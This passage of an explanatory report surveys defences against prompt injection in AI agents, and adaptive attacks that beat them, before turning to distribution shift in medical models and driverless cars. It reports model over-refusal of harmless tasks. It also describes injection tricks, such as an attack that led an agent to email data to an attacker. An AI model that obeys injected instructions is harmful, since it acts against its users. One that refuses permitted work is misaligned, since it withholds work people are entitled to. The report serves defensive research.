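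The results for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that agents may be harder to manipulate into taking harmful actions than into giving false answers. But a false answer can also do harm if the user acts on it, and an attacker who could adapt still got Sonnet 5 to change something in an application on 7.9% of the tasks where that was the attacker's goal.

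## What protects a language model or agent from manipulated input?

Developers can add warnings to the prompt, train the model on attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, or design the system so that injected text can do little harm. Prompts, training and filters can make attacks succeed less often, but researchers have beaten most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. Some system designs guarantee that outside text can't add steps to an agent's plan, but agents built this way complete fewer tasks.

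Many researchers measure both effects on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and 70 tools. Testers hide instructions in the data the tools return, then record how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. They also count how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack (clean tasks), because an agent could resist every attack by refusing every task.

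### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest defence is to change the text of the model's input, which an operator can do without retraining the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so that the model can more easily tell it from the user's request. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the attacker's instructions don't come last.

A defensive instruction helps only as far as the model's training has prepared it to respond. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an instruction that told a model to restate the user's goal and point out any injection before acting. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the instruction lowered the attack success rate only from 16.97% to 14.75%, and on banking tasks the rate rose from 31.25% to 36.81%. A version of the model trained for this kind of reflection had an attack success rate of 1.05% with the same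 instruction.

Prompts can also help against jailbreaks. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the safety instructions in its chat product improved how the model handled harmful requests, compared with the same model without a system prompt. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that the developer publishes with it.)

### Training on attacks

Developers can also train a model on inputs that contain injections. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe two common ways to do this. StruQ trains the model to respond as it should if the injection weren't there. Meta SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the attacker.

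Refusing is often enough to stop a jailbreak. An agent facing indirect injection has to ignore the attacker's sentence and still use the rest of the email or web page to do what the user asked. If the agent stopped at every suspicious sentence, any outsider could interrupt the user's work.

A trained defence may also work less well outside the usual tests. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared results on AgentDojo with those on a new benchmark that has more varied tasks and stronger attacks. The success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign rose from 1.9% to 9.0%, and the share of tasks it completed fell from about 80% to 53.4%.

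### Filters

A filter is a separate check on the text that enters or leaves the main model. It's often a small classifier trained on harmless text and known attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a two-stage arrangement in which a fast filter screens every tool output and a larger, slower model examines only what the filter flags. Companies already use this arrangement against other risks, and it costs less than a tenth as much as running the larger model on everything.

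If the injections in the fast filter's training data usually arrive at the same point in a conversation, the filter can learn to recognise that point instead of the injection. Testing on new data won't reveal the mistake if the new data has the same pattern. To correct this, the researchers added training examples of the same points in conversations without an injection, and of harmless text in the attack's format.

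A filter's false alarms can stop an agent from completing many legitimate tasks. *CT0* (2026) tested several filters on AgentDojo with two fixed attacks. One filter reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 in 64 runs, but it also reduced the number of clean tasks the agent completed from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another filter, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 clean tasks. A fixed list of text patterns blocked all the attacks, but the agent finished the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without a filter.

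Some filters rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the outside text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably changed what the model was doing. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the outside text, not the user.

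### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most designers had tested these defences on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak automated ones. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported on attacks against twelve published defences. Three used prompts, three used training, four were filters and two relied on secrets. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack:

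- Gradient attacks used the model's parameters to choose which tokens to replace. The researchers found these unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write attacks, using a score for each attempt.
- Search started from a pool of attempts and had a language model revise the promising ones after seeing how the target responded, for up to 800 queries.
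- In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to beat it, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. Against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the success rate rose from as low as 1% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% under adaptive search. Against Meta SecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against both StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. Against Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as on an undefended model.

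The results also depended on the model behind the agent. The table gives figures for two models on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Clean tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
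| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (secret) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, but adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. Fixed attacks also made spotlighting look more effective than it was. The 1% attack success rate with spotlighting came from a model already trained to resist injections, and the rate was only 5% without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting made almost no difference to either kind of attack. PIGuard did best on that model, but it also almost halved the number of clean tasks completed.

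People were better attackers than automated search. In each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best single competitor succeeded in 75%.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who has ample computing power and may know how the defence works. They say they aimed to learn whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Successful searches took few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. But the attacker could see how the agent responded to each query, which someone who plants text in a stranger's email usually can't. Such an attacker could practise on their own copy of the product, though the stranger's data and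 request would differ.

The study therefore does not show how much harder these defences make a real attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They did not test designs that plan an agent's actions before it reads outside text, because the attacks would be certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Does training on more attacks help?

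Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defences to early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Adversarial training worked better because it computed new attacks as the model changed. *PISmith* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models, OpenAI's GPT-Red, which trains an attacking model and several defending models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their task.

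OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and reports that the model fails several times less often than its predecessor on the company's hardest test of direct injection. The improvement may not extend to indirect injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes benchmark results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5.

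Developers commonly collect successful attacks and then train on them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a larger collection can produce a weaker agent. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

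The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 19 tasks (47.5%) and the copy trained on the smaller collection on 11 (27.5%). Both copies still did better than the original model. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model.

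PISmith's collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the three other comparisons, but only by one and two tasks. Both comparisons used another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and collections of almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). In the third, the larger collection produced the stronger agent by one task. The evidence that more attacks can make training less effective therefore comes mostly from one gap of eight tasks, and the two collections differed in more than size because they came from different tools.

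He and colleagues attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it is rewarded for reusing it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. Training a model on thousands of versions of one trick may teach it to resist only that trick.

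To test this, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy in each injection and grade how well the strategies collected so far explained a set of unseen attacks. For both tools, the grades stopped rising early in the run. They then built their own tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that earlier strategies don't explain. After training with PIPETTE, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and attackers who revised their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

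Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of clean tasks before training, about 16% after training to imitate correct responses on the two collections, and 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning. He and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is the reward, which is zero whether an agent obeys an injection or ignores it but stops early. PIPETTE also gives feedback on individual tokens, and the Qwen3-4B agent trained with it completed 64.95% of clean tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original.

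### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from 2025, doesn't depend on a model recognising an injection. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets a summary and sends it to the colleague.
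2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model never receives their contents.
3. A second, "quarantined" model summarises the notes. It has no tools, so an injection in the notes can distort the summary but can't make this model send an email.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before using a tool. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

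Injected text can't add a step to the program, but it can still influence which existing branches the program follows and put false statements in the summary. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system that also controls where information can flow.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but agents that use it complete far fewer tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), it reduced one agent's attack success rate from 28.3% to 0.4% and its clean-task completion from 87.0% to 40.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an agent using CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 clean tasks. Both papers propose competing defenses, so their researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform well. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints better results from CaMeL's designers. With OpenAI's o4-mini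 model, the agent completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on task type, and one attack in 963 succeeded.

Some tasks don't fit the design. A planning model can't write a program for "do what Dora asks in her last email" without reading the email. The model also has to know the format of a tool's output in advance. Strict policies rule out more tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, because many tasks required data flows that the policies forbade. The system can ask the user to approve such a flow, but security then depends on the user's judgement.

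CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without security policies on a set of professional tasks that several agents share. It lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside address. CaMeL kept the database agent and the coordinator to their original plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the injection in it, in its request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injection and added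 an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and outside data separately. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone, and zero with the fix. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that adaptive attacks might still succeed.

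Zero successful attacks in a test may show only that those attacks failed, but CaMeL's zero also reflects a limit on what injected text can do. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a check that can miss cases outside its test. The check examined tool inputs with names such as "recipient", but AgentDojo's email tool calls them "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

### The Rule of Two

A simpler approach is to limit what one agent can do in a single session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

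- it processes input that may be untrustworthy
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, depended on three properties of the assistant: it read untrusted input, had access to private data, and could send data out. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. A developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, give it no access to private messages, or require a person to approve each email to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent shouldn't act without supervision, which could be human approval or another reliable check.

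An agent may also change its permissions during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. An injection from the web might still mislead it, but could no longer make it send those files out.

Meta supports the rule with hypothetical examples, not measurements. The reasoning is sound for data theft but weaker for other harms, because an agent that reads the web and can post messages might spread an attacker's spam without access to private data. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't prevent spam or false answers, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without checking it.

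### Attempts and success rates

Developers increasingly publish attack success rates in their system cards, but a rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). PYMNTS reports a 1% attack success rate for Anthropic against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and says this is still a meaningful risk.

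Repeated attempts on the same target are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the figures would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so attempts that have failed on one scenario will probably keep failing. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than independent attempts would, as happened with GPT-5.5 in the BrowseSafe++ tests of web-browsing agents.

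Attacks succeed much less often against newer models in Gray Swan's tests. The Opus 5 system card, as quoted by Schneier on Security, reports that attackers succeeded against the model 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, the previous version, and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, this result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

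Attack success rates also vary between tests of the same model. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 5.9% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, but 30.7% on BrowseSafe++, which allowed up to 64 adapted attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts when it was writing code in a restricted setting. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

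Comparisons between companies need more care. *Beam Model Technical Report*, a developer's report from November 2026, describes a Gray Swan test in which an attacking agent called Shade inserts injections into 85 recorded agent sessions. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against them than against other models. A model may also behave unpredictably when it takes over partway through a session recorded with a different model.

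A low attack rate may also hide unnecessary refusals. In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model refuses malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their multi-agent version of AgentDojo. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

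## Why do models fail on unfamiliar inputs when nobody attacks them?

A trained model relies on patterns in its training data, and some of those patterns don't hold where people later use it. A hospital may treat different patients, a disease may become rarer, or a road may flood. Such a change can at once produce many inputs that the model gets wrong, whereas an attacker has to search for them.

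### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the probability that the two turn up together, and there are two ways to write it as a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. Researchers name a shift after the part that changes:

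- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A road-sign classifier trained in a sunny city receives more snowy photographs in winter, but a snow-covered stop sign is still a stop sign.
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Fewer patients have flu in summer, but those who have it show the same symptoms.
- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If a bank starts to count a loan as bad after 30 days without a payment instead of 90, customers with the same records become more likely to count as bad borrowers.

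Covariate shift wouldn't harm a model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly, but training fits a model only where it has examples. Label shift can do harm even if the model works exactly as well as before on each kind of case. Suppose a test detects 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of negative ones (its specificity). If 200 of 1,000 people are positive, the test gives 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alarms are right. If only 20 are positive, it gives 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and 27% are right. In general, with a share π of positive cases,

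share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. It rises from 94.0% to 94.9% in this example because most people are now negative and the test correctly identifies most of them.

If the new share π′ is known, software can correct the model's predicted probabilities by multiplying the odds by [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]. In the example, the odds that an alarm is right fall from 4.5 to 0.37, which again gives a probability of 27%. The correction recalibrates the probabilities but doesn't make the test better at separating positive cases from negative ones. Concept shift is harder to repair because someone has to collect new correct answers. A real change of setting usually mixes all three kinds of shift.

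### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't reliably predict it elsewhere. Training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it makes medical sense. The injection filter that learned to recognise a point in the conversation was also using a shortcut.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that their models could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such models learn. The images without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, while those with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408, taken mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Every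 systematic difference between the two collections therefore matched the diagnosis exactly, so a network could do well just by telling the collections apart.

The networks did well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. To see what the networks relied on, the researchers made saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that identify the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two collections.

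The researchers then swapped the markers between an image from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell about 280-fold for the other. When they instead swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, only four swaps raised the odds by more, and none lowered them by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the COVID-19 collection tended to be positioned that way.

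DeGrave and colleagues considered two other possible explanations for the poor results in Spain. The first was that large networks are especially prone to shortcuts, but simpler models did no better. The second was a concept shift, because X-rays published in papers tend to show signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests that can be positive when the lungs look normal. The performance gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

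A test at another hospital doesn't necessarily expose a shortcut. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex will do better than chance at both without using any signs of disease. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Better data collection helps, but differences between sources are easy to miss. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, although both the positive and negative images came from one region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an early collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The tests covered only these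 two shortcuts, so the three collections may contain others.

These networks probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed at least one of the published models, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

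### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it adequately.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing gives 0.5.

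The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also recognised many of the cases it caught themselves. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

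Much of the gap between the two AUCs may come from differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores from after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's model predicted sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. He says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

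Tests elsewhere gave very different results for the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83. In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table gives each system's results at the alert threshold that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

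| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score (0 to 100) | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get far too many alerts or miss far more cases.

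MetroHealth had the highest AUC in the table, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because far fewer of its patients had sepsis. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon and the model still separated patients equally well, about half of the alerts there would be right.

These results may make the model look somewhat better than it is. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Doctors could also see the alerts and might have ordered more tests and antibiotics in response. The study's definition of sepsis depends on such orders, so a false alert could have led to a patient being counted as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is some evidence against a large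 effect.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from doctors. They tested a locally trained second version on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. The patients and scores were the same each time, so changing the definition alone shifted the AUC by up to 0.09. This supports Singh's explanation for part of the 2021 gap.

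Performance also varied by type of ward. The model's AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A good hospital-wide average can therefore hide weaker performance on the sickest patients. Dutta and colleagues found no decline over the study's six months, but that is a short time for treatments or patients to change.

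Many hospitals haven't moved to the newer version. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using it and more than 100 still used the original.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well many models cope with the same shift. ImageNet-C, released in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and digital noise, to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths. Newer networks made fewer errors on the corrupted images, but mainly because they were more accurate overall. Corruption raised their error rates by about as much as it raised that of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

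Testing a model on artificial fog may not show how it will perform in a new hospital or country. WILDS, released in 2021, therefore collects ten datasets with changes in the data that arise in ordinary use. One tests a model on tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, another on photographs from new wildlife cameras, and another on satellite images from later years. Models did substantially worse on the unfamiliar data in every dataset, and training methods designed for distribution shift didn't close the gap.

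*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of familiar and unfamiliar test sets, including some from WILDS. On most pairs, a model's accuracy on the familiar data closely predicted its accuracy on the unfamiliar data. For example, if one model fell from 80% to 60% and another from 90% to 75%, a third would probably fall from 85% to about 67%. The pattern held across different model designs, training times and amounts of training data.

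This result is encouraging for developers because ordinary improvements also help on unfamiliar data. But the line describes how models rank, and every model on it may still lose a lot of accuracy on that data. The relationship was also weaker in some cases, including certain corruptions and the tissue slides.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data if the training set has wrong labels and many irrelevant features. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on something other than the relevant features. Irrelevant features may do little harm while they vary as they did in training, but may cause errors once that pattern changes. Shortcuts can make this worse by drawing the model away from the more complicated features it needs.

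A hospital choosing between two X-ray models can't assume that the one with the better published accuracy will do better on its own patients. The published figure may reflect a shortcut that works only at the developer's hospital.

### Have larger models and broader data closed the gap?

Broader training data has made a large difference for images. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, learned from 400 million captioned internet images. It classified 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as a standard network trained on ImageNet. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, CLIP got 60% right and the standard network 25%. CLIP did far better on unfamiliar images than most earlier models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

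CLIP may do well on sketches because models trained on enough varied data learn what objects look like in general and can recognise them in new forms. Another possible explanation is that the internet contains plenty of sketches, so they were unfamiliar to the standard network but not to CLIP. The second explanation gives much less reason to expect good results on inputs that are rare even on the internet, such as scans from an unusual machine.

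Language models' training data may include the problems that researchers use to test them, or close copies. MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark, makes two kinds of small wording changes to 279 difficult competition problems. The first kind leaves the original solution method intact, while the second makes it fail. On problems with the second kind of change, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models sometimes applied the original method even though it no longer worked.

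This looks much like a shortcut, since a problem's wording usually indicates the right method but doesn't guarantee it. Some of the fall may simply be because the altered problems can also be harder, possibly for people too. The two models are also well out of date.

Results on new problems show that later systems do more than repeat solutions they have seen. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers choose problems that are new to the contestants, so the models couldn't simply have memorised the answers. But the problems came from familiar branches of mathematics and followed a familiar format. Success on them is strong evidence that models can combine known methods in new ways, but weaker evidence of how they handle situations of a kind they have never met.

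The results for agents are less favourable. Meta's hardened model completed far fewer tasks on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more varied, than on AgentDojo. As with MATH-Perturb, the new tasks may have been harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

As training covers more of the world, failures on unfamiliar inputs may become rare, or broader training may only move the edge of what is familiar while people use the models for more demanding work beyond it. The evidence partly supports both views. Models now handle many inputs that earlier models got wrong, but a developer can't tell from an average score which inputs are still unfamiliar to a model. In medicine, the sepsis results also suggest that data from the place of use can be more useful than a larger general collection, although the second version of the sepsis model changed in other ways too, and none of the four health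 systems tested it without local adjustment.

### Slowing down for a flood

Flooded roads caused serious trouble for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, even though it has far more driving experience than any human. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, its cars had driven 170 million miles without a driver by spring 2026 and were making over half a million trips a week.

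On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in its recall filing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) that the car had detected water that might be too deep and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into a creek. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

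The car's software detected the hazard but responded by slowing down, which is sensible for a puddle but not for deep water. A better detector of floods or unfamiliar scenes wouldn't have been enough unless its output also made the car stop or take another route. The filing gives no cause. The Next Web blames the lack of a rule that would stop the car for water, which fits Waymo's description of the event.

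On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict its cars when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This temporary measure depended on predicting where floods would occur, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall. On 20 May, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert, and another empty Waymo car got stuck. According to The Washington Times (2026), one passenger told a local television station that her car had driven into a pool of water without slowing as much as she expected.

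Waymo then suspended its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as Transport Topics reported in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio, the fifth city, had been without service since late April.

Stopping for all water would cause problems of its own. In early May, a Waymo car blocked traffic on a wet street in Austin while human drivers in the next lane got through easily, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. If driving into a flood costs L and stopping without need costs C, a car should stop when the probability p that the water is too deep satisfies

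p > C / L

If a flood is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever p is above 0.1%. It would then stop for many harmless puddles unless it could judge depth very well. An unnecessary stop on a fast road can also cause a crash, which raises C and therefore the threshold.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta later in May. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer quoted in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), called this premature and wanted companies to prove their cars are safe in bad weather before they carry passengers. Such tests could cover floods and other hazards that someone has thought to include. In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, over two other problems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars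 had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

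## Can a model tell that an input is unfamiliar?

Software can often flag inputs that look nothing like a model's training data, but it misses many unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble that data. The model's own confidence is unreliable for this purpose because softmax only compares the available categories with one another. Researchers have developed many other detectors, but none works well on every kind of unfamiliar input.

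### Why confidence misleads

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 answers with 80% confidence, about 800 should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

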